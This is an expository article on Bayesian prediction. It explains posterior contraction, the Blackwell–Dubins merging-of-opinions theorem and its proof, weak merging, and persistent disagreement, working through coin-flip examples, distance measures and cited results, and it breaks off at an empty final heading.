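# Posterior contraction, merging of opinions and Bayesian prediction from finite data

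## What would it mean for a Bayesian learner to be guaranteed to predict well?

To make predictions, a Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over candidate models of the data and revises it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. After the learner has updated on n examples, how large can its error on the next one be? Two families of theorems often give people reason to expect a small error. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two forecasters who agree on which events are possible come to agree about the future as they watch the same data. In 2000 Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, showed how fast a learner's probability concentrates around the distribution that generates the data. Neither result alone bounds the error after n examples. Explaining why requires some definitions, all of which a coin can illustrate.

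### Bayes' rule and the coin

The *prior* is the learner's probability distribution over models before it sees any data. The *likelihood* of a model is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the *posterior*. The learner forecasts the next observation using the *posterior predictive distribution*, which is the average of all the models' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

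Take a coin with an unknown probability p of heads. A convenient prior is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). A particular sequence of n flips with k heads has likelihood p^k × (1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two just adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. The predictive probability of heads is the mean of this posterior:

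(a + k) / (a + b + n)

So the prior acts like a + b imaginary flips, a of them heads, which the learner adds to the real ones.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with code, follows two people with opposite prejudices about such a coin. A skeptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior initially gives heads a probability of 1/9, about 0.11. An optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior gives it 8/9, about 0.89. If ten flips produce seven heads, the skeptic's probability rises to 8/19, or 0.42, and the optimist's falls to 15/19, or 0.79. If they instead see 100 flips with 65 heads, their probabilities become 0.61 and 0.67. After n flips, the gap between them is 7/(n + 9), regardless of how many were heads.

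### Error on the next flip

Suppose the coin's real probability of heads is 0.65. This gives the *true distribution*, P0, which is fixed and unknown to both forecasters. A loss function scores a prediction against the outcome, and the *test error* of a trained predictor is its expected loss on data it was not trained on. Some of that loss is unavoidable, so *excess risk* is defined as the test error minus the lowest test error any predictor could have under P0.

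Under zero-one loss, a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a right guess has a loss of 0. The best strategy for this coin is to guess heads every time, which is wrong 35% of the time. After the ten flips above, the skeptic still thinks tails more likely and guesses tails, with a test error of 0.65 and an excess risk of 0.30. The optimist guesses heads and has zero excess risk, even though a forecast of 0.79 is well above the true probability of 0.65. After the 100 flips, both have zero excess risk, although neither has the correct value of p.

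Log loss is stricter. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so any inaccuracy in the forecast raises the expected loss. The floor for this coin is 0.647. The skeptic's excess risk is 0.106 after the ten flips and 0.004 after the hundred; the optimist's is 0.052 and then 0.001. "Predicts well" therefore has meaning only once the loss is specified. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, use the same split between floor and excess to define two kinds of uncertainty: an aleatoric part, which would remain even if the learner knew the model's parameters, and an epistemic part, which comes from not knowing them and is the only part that more data can reduce.

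"Out of sample" is ambiguous too. It can mean new draws from the distribution that produced the training data, as in the definition of test error above. In ordinary use it often means data from somewhere else, such as next year's patients or another country's roads. Suppose that after the 100 flips somebody swaps the coin for one that lands heads 30% of the time. Both forecasters go on guessing heads and are wrong 70% of the time, while the best guesser would be wrong 30% of the time. Their excess risk is 0.40, and more flips of the old coin would not reduce it. A guarantee about new draws from the same distribution does not cover this kind of shift.

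### Three distances between forecasts

Theorems about Bayesian learning mostly concern how far one probability distribution is from another, and they use three measures.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. If one coin lands heads with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.30, the distance between their distributions for a single flip is 0.45.

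*Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of the probabilities. We square the difference between the two roots for each outcome, add up the squares and take the square root of the sum. For the same two coins, this gives √((√0.75 − √0.30)² + (√0.25 − √0.70)²) ≈ 0.46. The maximum is √2.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with one distribution when another is true. If the 0.75 coin is the true one and the forecaster uses 0.30, the divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.30) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.70), or 0.43. The skeptic's excess log loss of 0.106 was the KL divergence from a truth of 0.65 to a forecast of 0.42. KL divergence is not symmetric, and it can be infinite. Forecasting a fair coin as two-headed gives an infinite divergence, while forecasting a two-headed coin as fair gives ln 2, or about 0.69.

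| Heads probabilities | Total variation | Hellinger | KL if the first coin is true | KL if the second coin is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 and 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 and 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.52 | infinite | 0.29 |

In total variation, the 0.75 coin is closer to the two-headed coin than to the 0.30 coin, but in Hellinger distance it is closer to the 0.30 coin. The KL entry is infinite because a forecaster who rules out tails incurs an infinite log loss the first time tails comes up. Ghosal and colleagues use a total variation distance that runs from 0 to 2, twice the one here.

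### Limits, rates and finite-sample bounds

If the skeptic keeps flipping the coin, the forecast converges to p with probability one, because the share of heads tends to p and the nine imaginary flips count for less and less. This describes the *limit* of an infinite sequence of flips and does not determine how close the forecast is to p after any particular number of them.

The forecast's distance from p also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is a *rate*, which is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. *A Bayesian One-Sample Test for the Mean of Functional Data* (2026) gives the standard definition. A random quantity Yₙ decays at rate aₙ if, for every ε > 0, there exist numbers N and M such that the probability of Yₙ exceeding M × aₙ is below ε for all n greater than N. The definition only requires that N and M exist, so they may be unknown, and M could be 2 or 2 billion.

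A *finite-sample bound* gives an error margin and a probability for a specific number of observations. After 1,000 flips, with probability at least 0.95, the skeptic's forecast lies within 0.051 of p, whatever p is. Most of that margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expectation, which here keeps the share of heads within 0.043 of p. The rest, at most 8/1,009, accounts for the prior's effect on the forecast. The bound holds at every sample size but is informative only at large ones. At ten flips, the same calculation gives a margin of 0.85, which is nearly useless.

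A second, more stubborn skeptic shows how these statements differ. This person has a Beta(1,000,000, 8,000,000) prior, so their forecast also starts at 0.11. It converges to p at the same 1/√n rate as the ordinary skeptic's, but after 1,000 flips with 650 heads, the ordinary skeptic forecasts 0.645 and the stubborn one 0.111. Only a finite-sample bound would have distinguished the two in advance.

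### Whose probability?

The phrase "with probability 0.95" is incomplete until we specify what is random. In the bound above, the coin is fixed and only the flips vary. If many learners each saw a fresh set of 1,000 flips of the same coin, at least 95% of them would end up within the margin. This is the frequentist reading, in which the probability is calculated under a fixed truth.

The other reading treats p itself as random. Somebody draws p from the learner's prior, then flips a coin with that p, and the guarantee averages over both steps. Xu and Raginsky work in this setting and contrast it with analyses that assume the data come from one fixed model. One of their results is a finite-sample bound that still averages over the learner's prior. At every n, the learner's smallest achievable excess log loss is at most 1/n times the mutual information between parameters and data, which is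 roughly how much the data reveal about the parameters on average.

The two readings can give very different numbers for the same person. After ten flips, the skeptic's excess log loss averages 0.024 if nature draws p from the skeptic's prior. If the coin is the 0.65 coin, the average over possible sets of ten flips is 0.150, more than six times as much. The Beta(1, 8) prior gives only about one chance in 4,400 to a p of 0.65 or more, so such coins barely affect the prior average, and a guarantee based on that average is reassuring to someone who believes the prior.

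The classic guarantee is Joseph Doob's 1949 consistency theorem. As outlined in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018), if the true parameter is drawn from the prior and the data come from that parameter, then under very general conditions the posterior concentrates around the truth with probability one. Equivalently, the posterior is consistent at every fixed parameter value outside some set to which the prior gives probability zero. The theorem does not identify this set, so nobody can use it to check whether the posterior is consistent at a given value, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls a major drawback. For example, a Beta prior gives probability zero to every single value of p, including 0.65, so the theorem alone does not rule out inconsistency there. For the coin, the law of large numbers proves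 consistency directly, but richer models may not allow such a direct proof.

How much this matters depends on the model. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the degenerate example of a learner whose prior puts all its mass on zero. This learner can never discover any other value, but Doob's theorem still holds trivially, because the prior gives every other value probability zero. Miller thinks such examples miss the point. With a sensible prior on finitely many parameters, the exceptional set has zero volume. But Miller accepts that the theorem doesn't guarantee consistency at any given point, and that with infinitely many parameters the exceptional set can be very large even when the prior looks reasonable. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, concludes that Doob's result may be enough for a Bayesian, but that a frequentist needs a stronger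 guarantee and so must accept a narrower choice of priors.

### Where the two famous theorems fall

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns two forecasters who at each step issue forecasts for the infinite future, as Vovk (2023) describes the setting in *Convergence of opinions*. The theorem is a limit result, and its "with probability one" refers to the probabilities of one of the forecasters. QuantEcon simulated the skeptic and the optimist on 80 coins drawn from the skeptic's prior. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole remaining sequence still averaged 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. Both figures are compatible with the theorem because it gives no rate of convergence. The theorem of Ghosal and colleagues does give a rate, under a fixed truth. It states conditions under which the posterior probability of models farther than M × εₙ from P0 tends to zero,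 for a shrinking sequence εₙ and "for sufficiently large M". *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) likewise defines posterior contraction as convergence under the true parameter. Newer theorems of this family can cover prediction itself, in the same form. For example, *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities Based on Orthogonal Polynomials* (2026) bounds the risk of the posterior predictive density, averaged over repeated samples from the true distribution, with constants and a starting sample size that may depend on the prior's settings and on fixed features of the problem.

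## What did Blackwell and Dubins prove?

Blackwell and Dubins published their theorem in 1962 in a five-page paper, *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*. It grew out of an earlier result of Blackwell's about the decimal digits of a number drawn from any distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that has a density. As the digits are read one at a time, the conditional distribution of the remaining digits, given those already read, tends to that of uniformly random digits with probability one. The 1962 paper proves convergence in a stronger sense and for far more general pairs of forecasts.

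Let P and Q be two forecasters' probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations x₁, x₂, and so on. After the first n observations, each forecaster conditions on them and arrives at a forecast of everything still to come. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between these two forecasts. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The theorem, apart from one technical condition on P, is:

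If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability one.

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, merging has probability one under Q, but not necessarily under P. Suppose the forecaster who uses Q is certain that a coin has two heads, while the forecaster who uses P gives that a probability of one half and otherwise expects a fair coin. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, so the first forecaster is certain that they will merge. After ten heads in a row, dₙ is 1/1,025. But the second forecaster initially gives a 50% chance to a fair coin, which would eventually produce a tail, an outcome to which Q gives probability zero. Both forecasters are certain that they will merge only if each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

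Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, reproduces the page on which Blackwell and Dubins interpret their result. Two people who agree only on which events have positive probability are certain that, after enough observations, their opinions will "become and remain close". This closeness holds for all events at once. The page also includes the statistician Leonard Savage's observation that, if both people think the data are independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter, they need only check absolute continuity between their priors on that parameter, because the same relation then holds between P and Q. The skeptic's Beta(1, 8) and the optimist's Beta(8, 1) both have positive density everywhere between 0 and 1, so the theorem applies to them in both directions.

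Blackwell and Dubins also caution that two people's forecasts may not merge unless they see the data and condition on them. Suppose two people know that a coin lands heads with probability either 0.30 or 0.75, and one gives the first possibility a probability of 0.2 while the other gives it 0.6. If they forecast flips 1,001 onwards without seeing the first thousand, they disagree by 0.4 in total variation, exactly as much as they do about flips 1 onwards.

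### Whose certainty?

Savage and his coauthors suggested that merging is one reason people call empirical research objective. The philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman objected that theorems of this kind show what Bayesians believe will happen to their opinions, which may not be what will happen. Nielsen (2019), in *Essays on Learning and Induction*, accepts this objection and shows that a Bayesian's probabilities settle down without the qualification "with probability one" if and only if the prior probabilities of the things the person learns never become arbitrarily small. Coin flips still need the qualification, because under either Beta prior the probability of the exact record of flips shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

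### The "predictive" condition

The technical condition is that P be *predictive*. For every n there must be a rule that turns any observed past into a probability distribution for the future, and averaging the rule's forecasts over all possible pasts must give back P. Mathematicians now call such a rule a regular conditional probability.

For coin flips, the rule is ordinary conditioning, which divides by the probability of the observed past. That formula fails if each observation is, for example, a temperature with unlimited decimal places, because every exact past then has probability zero. A suitable rule usually still exists. QuantEcon guarantees one by requiring observations to take values in a standard Borel space, a class that includes the real numbers and finite lists of them. Blackwell and Dubins called their condition "mild" and knew of no natural probability that violates it.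 If P meets the condition, so does every Q absolutely continuous with respect to P.

### How the proof works

The proof, as QuantEcon presents it, follows the *likelihood ratio* Zₙ, which is the probability Q gave to the first n observations divided by the probability P gave to them. Let Q be the skeptic and P the optimist. If the first flip is heads, Z₁ is (1/9)/(8/9), or 1/8. If it is tails, Z₁ is 8. The optimist gives heads a probability of 8/9, so his expected value of Z₁ is 8/9 × 1/8 + 1/9 × 8 = 1, which is also the ratio before any flips. At every later step, the expected next value of the ratio under P also equals its current value. A process with this property is a *martingale*, and Doob proved that a martingale that never goes negative converges with probability one.

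Call the limit Z. Absolute continuity ensures that the Q-probability of any event is the P-expectation of Z over that event, and that Zₙ is P's expectation of Z given the first n observations. For the two coin forecasters, Z = ((1 − p)/p)⁷, where p is the long-run share of heads. If p is 0.65, Z is about 1/76. As the flips accumulate, the optimist's probability for the record settles at about 76 times the skeptic's, and the evidence for one over the other stops growing.

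The next step expresses dₙ in terms of these ratios. Given the first n observations, the density of Q's forecast relative to P's is Z/Zₙ. Total variation distance is half the expected absolute difference between that density and 1, so

dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given x₁, …, xₙ ] / (2Zₙ)

Before any flips Z₀ is 1, and for the skeptic and the optimist the formula gives d₀ = 254/256, or 0.99.

It remains to show that this fraction goes to zero. The denominator Zₙ could prevent this only by tending to zero. Zₙ tends to Z, and the Q-probability that Z = 0 is the P-expectation of Z over that event, which is zero. So with Q-probability one the denominator converges to a positive number.

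The numerator is P's expectation of |Z − Zₙ| given only the first n observations. Rare, enormous values of Z could keep this expectation large even though |Z − Zₙ| goes to zero along the sequence. Z has such values in the coin example, because ((1 − p)/p)⁷ grows without limit as p approaches zero. The proof therefore splits Z at a cap M into min(Z, M) and the excess over M. The capped part is bounded, so its contribution to the numerator goes to zero. The excess contributes at most twice its conditional expectation, which tends to twice the actual excess on the sequence at hand. Since Z is finite on that sequence, any M above its value there makes the excess zero. Hence the numerator and dₙ both go to zero.

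### Two forecasters and one coin

QuantEcon ran the skeptic and the optimist on 600 simulated flips of a coin with a fixed heads probability of 0.65. Over the run, dₙ fell from 0.99 to 0.23. About 64.3% of the flips were heads, so the two forecasts for flip 601 are 0.635 and 0.647. These differ by only 0.012, even though dₙ is still 0.23.

The reason is that dₙ covers the entire future, and an infinite future would determine p exactly, so for this model dₙ equals the total variation distance between the two posteriors for p. For example, the optimist now gives a probability of roughly 0.62 to the event that the long-run share of heads exceeds 0.641, while the skeptic gives it roughly 0.39. The posteriors' centres are close together, but each posterior has a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so the small gap between the centres still makes a noticeable difference to such probabilities.

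For a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads, QuantEcon's normal approximation gives dₙ ≈ 5.85/√n. By that formula, dₙ would reach 0.01 after about 340,000 flips, while the gap between the forecasts for the next flip falls below 0.01 after about 700. The rate for dₙ comes from the Beta model, not from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The theorem does not cover this run, because both forecasters give probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 0.65. Merging here follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which both posteriors approach the same normal curve around the observed share of heads.

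The 80 coins that QuantEcon drew from the skeptic's prior do fall under the theorem. Between 500 and 2,000 flips, the mean of dₙ fell from 0.49 to 0.30, and the share of runs with dₙ below 0.30 rose from 14% to 68%. The five slowest runs all had heads probabilities below 0.004, where the optimist's prior puts almost no weight. If 2,000 flips of such a coin produce three heads, the skeptic's probability of heads on the next flip is 0.0020. The optimist's is 0.0055, nearly three times as high, and dₙ is still about 0.82.

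### No rate, no sample size, no steady progress

No sample size is large enough for every case the theorem covers. For example, two forecasters might both think a coin is fair on every flip except the millionth, for which one gives heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, yet dₙ is 0.8 until the millionth flip and zero from then on. Replacing a million with a larger number delays merging for as long as we like, so any guaranteed rate requires further assumptions about P and Q.

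Nor does the distance have to fall along the way. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under P | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability under Q | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The initial distance is 0.200. A first observation reveals whether the outcome is in {1, 2} or in {3, 4, 5}. In the first case P splits its probability equally between 1 and 2 while Q puts all of its probability on 2, and the distance rises to 0.5. In the second case it falls to 1/6. Q gives these cases probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so the expected distance after the observation is 0.233 under Q. Under P it is 0.300, so both are higher than the initial distance. A second observation then identifies the outcome and the distance drops to zero. Two people can therefore share a piece of evidence, update on it correctly,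 and both expect in advance that it will increase the distance between their opinions. For the skeptic and the optimist, QuantEcon checked every possible record of fewer than 400 flips and found that the next flip always lowers the expected distance.

Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, knows of no result that gives the missing rate for forecasts of the infinite future, and considers it "not obvious" how to obtain one. The million-flip example shows that such a rate could not depend on n alone.

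Disagreement between forecasts of the next observation is easier to bound. Vovk describes a gambler who starts with one unit of play money against each of two forecasters and bets at that forecaster's own odds, without ever going into debt. Large winnings discredit the forecaster. The gambler can bet so that, after any number of rounds, the sum of the squared total variation distances between the two next-step forecasts is at most ln K₁ + ln K₂, where K₁ and K₂ are the gambler's fortunes against the two forecasters. If neither fortune has passed 1,000, the sum is at most 13.8, and the forecasters have differed by more than 0.1 on at most 1,381 occasions. This is a finite-sample bound on disagreement, but it does not determine when those occasions occur.

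### Why the forecasters must agree on what is possible

Suppose one person is certain that a coin's heads probability is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, so neither ever updates. Their forecasts for the next flip always differ by 0.45, and dₙ is always 1, because the first is sure that the long-run share of heads will be 0.30 and the second is sure that it won't. Their distributions are *mutually singular*, meaning that some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second. Yet both people consider every finite record of flips possible, so agreement about which finite records can occur isn't enough for the theorem to apply.

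Two forecasters can even converge on the next observation while their forecasts of the whole sequence remain mutually singular. Suppose one expects every observation to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other agrees except for giving the m-th observation a mean of 2/√m. Their next-step forecasts grow arbitrarily close, but dₙ stays at 1. If the second forecaster's means are 2/m instead, the two do merge, and dₙ falls to about 0.08 after 100 observations, because the squares of 2/m have a finite sum and the squares of 2/√m do not. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 that for independent observations like these, if the two forecasts of each single observation are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, the forecasts of the whole sequence are either mutually absolutely continuous or mutually singular.

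When observations are not independent, the probability of merging can lie strictly between 0 and 1. Vovk considers two forecasters who agree on everything except that each gives a one-in-a-million chance to an event that the other rules out. Absolute continuity fails in both directions, so the theorem does not apply directly. But if the first forecaster sets aside the event that the second rules out, the theorem applies to the rest, so this forecaster can still be 99.9999% sure of merging. If that event occurs, the first forecaster becomes convinced of it while the second still gives it probability zero, and dₙ tends to 1.

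In a chapter, Nielsen and Rush Stewart treat this possibility as a serious objection to using the theorem as an account of rational consensus. They argue that people have no obligation to agree on which events have probability zero, and that there is no reason to think they do. If two Bayesians don't agree on this, their opinions can polarize even when they share an infinite stream of evidence. How serious the objection is depends on the probability the forecasters give to the disputed events, which was one in a million in Vovk's example but could be one half.

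Vovk remedies this by dropping absolute continuity and using the gambler again. Either the two forecasts of the infinite future merge in total variation, or the gambler's winnings against at least one of the forecasters grow without limit. In the example of the two people who are certain of different coins, the gambler can ruin at least one of them however the coin lands. This version does not depend on either forecaster's beliefs about the future, but it still gives no rate of merging.

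Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, prove that absolute continuity is "(essentially) necessary" for the original form of merging. If P gives every finite record a positive probability and P's forecasts merge with Q's, then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. The condition on finite records is needed because P's conditional forecast is undefined after a record to which P gave probability zero. To see why the result holds for ordinary probabilities, suppose some event has probability zero under P and 0.1 under Q. P's forecast of the event stays at zero after every record. Q's forecast can change, but its average under Q is always 0.1. The average of dₙ under Q therefore never falls below 0.1, so the forecasts do not merge.

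### Probabilities that are only finitely additive

Blackwell and Dubins assumed that all probabilities are *countably additive*. This means that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms for rational preference, a standard foundation for subjective probability, require this only for finite lists. Pomatto and colleagues show that this weaker requirement does not guarantee merging.

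In a fair-coin version of their counterexample, one forecaster is certain that the coin is fair and will stay fair. The other gives that probability one half, and gives the other half to the coin being fair until some unknown date and landing tails on every flip afterwards. The second forecaster is certain that any such date is finite, but gives each particular date probability zero. Countable additivity forbids this, because the probabilities of all the dates would then add up to zero instead of one half.

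The first forecaster's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the second's, since the second gives it half the weight. But the second forecaster never learns anything about the switch. After any number of flips, the probability that the switch date has passed is still zero, so both hypotheses give the observed flips the same probability. The second forecaster's probability that heads will come up infinitely often therefore remains one half, while the first forecaster's remains one. A countably additive forecaster would have to give some dates positive probability and would grow more doubtful of a switch as those dates passed without one.

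Two people can therefore satisfy Savage's axioms, start with compatible opinions and disagree forever. Pomatto and colleagues also show that, for sequences of coin flips, P merges with every Q that is absolutely continuous with respect to it if and only if P is not a mixture of two different probabilities that both agree with P on every finite record. All countably additive probabilities satisfy this condition, and so do some that are only finitely additive. The second forecaster's opinion does not, because it is such a mixture.

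## Do a Bayesian's forecasts merge with the truth?

Blackwell and Dubins compared two people's forecasts, but one of the two distributions in their theorem can also be the one that generates the data. Let Q be the true process and P the learner's forecast, which is the average of the candidate models weighted by the prior. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, the learner's forecast of the entire future converges to the correct one with probability one under Q. QuantEcon presents this as the most direct application of the theorem and a strong form of Bayesian consistency. However, the condition fails for a coin of unknown bias and an ordinary prior.

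### The long-run share of heads

Suppose the coin's heads probability is 0.65 and the learner has a Beta prior. Let T be the event that the share of heads tends to 0.65 as the flips continue. T has probability one under the true process Q, by the law of large numbers. But the learner's distribution P gives T probability zero, as the skeptic's and the optimist's did, so Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P.

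After any finite number of flips, the true probability of T is still one, because T depends only on the long run. The learner's posterior is another Beta distribution, which gives the exact value 0.65 probability zero, so the learner still assigns T probability zero. The total variation distance between the learner's forecast of all remaining flips and the correct forecast is therefore 1 for every n.

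Yet the forecast for the next flip converges to the true value, 0.65, whenever the share of heads does. This event, T, has probability one under the true distribution.

Between these extremes, the distance depends on how far ahead the learner looks. Suppose the skeptic, who started with a Beta(1, 8) prior, has seen 650 heads in 1,000 flips. A normal approximation gives these distances from the correct forecast:

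| Future flips covered by the forecast | Total variation distance from the truth |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.93 |
| all | 1 |

The skeptic's posterior for p has a standard deviation of about 0.015, which hardly affects the forecast of one flip. But the share of heads in a million flips will almost certainly lie within 0.002 of 0.65, and both the skeptic and the optimist spread their forecasts over a much wider range. Their forecasts merge with each other, but each stays at distance 1 from the truth.

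The same reasoning covers any *identifiable i.i.d. family*, meaning a set of models in which observations are independent draws from one distribution and different parameter values give different distributions. Absolute continuity then holds if and only if the prior gives the true parameter positive probability. If that probability is w > 0, then P(A) is at least w × Q(A) for every event A, so every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P. If the prior gives the true parameter probability zero, an event like T has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P.

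Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction*, shows that no forecaster can merge with every coin. Such a forecaster would need to give positive probability to the event "the share of heads tends to p" for every p between 0 and 1. These events exclude one another, so at most ten can have probability 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. Only countably many can therefore have positive probability, but there are uncountably many values of p. Ryabko suggests that merging is too strong a standard for many, perhaps most, practical applications.

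### Weak merging

In a repeated game, players can use Bayes' rule to learn how their opponents will play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if each player's forecasts merge with the actual course of play, the players' behavior converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by being the only one to change strategy. But players who discount later payoffs have no use for information about the infinite future, so game theorists also had reason to want a weaker standard. Kalai and Lehrer therefore studied several senses of merging in *Weak and strong merging of opinions* (1992).

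P *weakly merges* with Q if, for every fixed k, the largest difference between their probabilities for events settled within the next k observations tends to zero, with Q-probability one. Noguchi (2015) explains in *Merging with a set of probability measures* that when each observation has finitely many possible values, it is enough to check the forecast for the next observation. By the argument above, a learner with a Beta prior weakly merges with every coin.

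Other priors work too. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) cites a theorem that David Freedman proved in 1963 for repeated trials with finitely many outcomes, such as rolls of a die. The posterior concentrates around the true chances if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them, however small. The prior may give the exact values probability zero.

No prior weakly merges with every possible process. For any learner, there is a sequence of coin flips in which each flip is the outcome the learner considers less likely. This sequence is deterministic, so the correct forecast always gives the next flip's outcome probability 1, while the learner never gives it more than 1/2.

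Noguchi identifies exactly which sets of processes one prior can learn to predict. A *conditioning rule* sorts all possible histories into finitely many classes, and a process fits the rule if any two histories in the same class lead to nearly the same probabilities for the next observation. For independent flips of one coin, one class is enough. If the chance of rain depends only on whether it rained yesterday, two are enough. Noguchi proves that one prior can weakly merge with every process in a set if and only if there is a countable list of rules such that each process eventually fits some rule on the list, to any desired accuracy. One prior can therefore learn every Markov chain, whether the next observation depends on the last one, the last two or the last fifty. Noguchi builds such a prior from the frequencies observed within each class.

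Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, relax the standard further. Their "almost weak merging" allows near-future forecasts to keep being wrong at some times, as long as the share of such times tends to zero. They show that this happens, even without absolute continuity, whenever the prior is "diffused around" the true process, which roughly means that it gives weight to processes close to the true one.

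### When the models can be put in a list

The learner's forecasts fully merge with the truth if the models form a countable list, each has positive prior probability, and the true process is one of them. The inequality P(A) ≥ w × Q(A) then holds, where w is the prior weight of the true model. Hutter (2009) stresses in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that this requires no other assumption about the models. The data need not be independent, and the process need not be stable over time, so the result covers models of weather or stock markets in which one event can change everything afterwards. Hutter proves the same for a learner who, instead of averaging the models, always forecasts with the one that gives the shortest combined description of model and data. Neither result gives an explicit bound for forecasts of the infinite future.

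A learner's forecast of the entire future can depend heavily on the prior probability of a single value. Suppose a coin has true bias 0.65 and lands heads 390 times in 600 flips. One learner starts with a uniform prior on the bias p, while a second gives probability one half to p being exactly 0.65 and spreads the other half uniformly. After the flips, the second learner's probability that p is exactly 0.65 is about 0.95, so their forecast of the entire future is at distance 0.05 from the truth, while the first learner's is still at distance 1. Yet their probabilities of heads on the next flip are nearly the same, 0.6495 for the first learner and 0.6500 for the second. If the true bias had been 0.66, both learners' forecasts of the entire future would have stayed at distance 1 however many flips they saw.

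Hutter calls countability the severest restriction of the result, and suggests that one might keep only parameter values that a computer can calculate, of which there are countably many. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”*, think that restrictions of this kind beg the question when two people have to agree on the list, because there are uncountably many possible lists and "so much initial agreement accomplishes most of the learning by itself." A lone learner doesn't have to agree with anyone, but risks leaving the truth off the list. According to Ryabko, if any forecaster merges with every process in a class, then so does some Bayesian mixture of countably many processes from that class, which leaves little to gain by looking beyond lists.

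### Does merging make priors harmless?

Critics of Bayesianism complain that it lets people start from any prior they like. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe how Savage, and later Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, used merging to reply that the initial differences are temporary. Schervish and Seidenfeld extended the theorem from two people to communities in which a finite group agrees on which events are possible and everyone else's opinion is a weighted average of the group's opinions. The whole community then merges uniformly, because no two members are ever farther apart than the most distant pair in the finite group. For example, if a thousand other people held mixtures of the skeptic's and the optimist's opinions, no two people in the community would be more than 0.23 apart after the 600 simulated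 flips described earlier.

Patrick Suppes wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions". The merging theorem supports this only in the limit, and all actual disputes take place on finite evidence. The five-outcome example in the previous section showed that shared evidence can increase the overall distance between two Bayesians. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that it can also make them disagree about a claim on which they initially agreed. In a version of one of their examples, two people give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to its having rained in Lima yesterday, and someone is about to flip a fair coin that is independent of the weather. Both people give a probability of one half to the claim "either it rained and the coin lands heads, or it stayed dry and the coin lands tails". If the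 coin lands heads, the claim becomes equivalent to rain, and both people, updating correctly, move to 0.1 and 0.9, while tails would move them to 0.9 and 0.1.

Nielsen and Stewart give a criterion for when evidence moves two people further apart on a claim, with the less confident person becoming less confident and the more confident person becoming more so. This happens exactly when the less confident person considers the evidence less likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and the other considers it more likely. So people can move apart just because they disagree about what the evidence means. The merging theorem allows any amount of such divergence before opinions merge, so we cannot appeal to eventual agreement to show that one side of a present dispute is being irrational.

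The second weak point is the assumption of absolute continuity, meaning that people agree on what is possible. This is a modest assumption with finitely many outcomes, but Miller and Sanchirico explain why it is demanding for infinite sequences. If some statistic of the data, such as the share of heads, converges to a value with P-probability one, absolute continuity requires it to converge to the same value with Q-probability one. This has to hold for every statistic anyone could define. Nielsen and Stewart add that absolute continuity is a poor measure of closeness, because it can hold when two people give an event probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 but fails if they give it 0.000001 and zero.

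*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a later paper by Miller and Sanchirico, makes the point with priors chosen at random from all possible priors over infinite sequences. With probability one, two such priors have no chance of merging, even weakly. Real people's priors are not random, and the skeptic and the optimist merge because both assume independent flips of one coin. Much of the merging that its defenders credit to Bayes' rule therefore comes from this shared assumption.

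### Consensus or polarization

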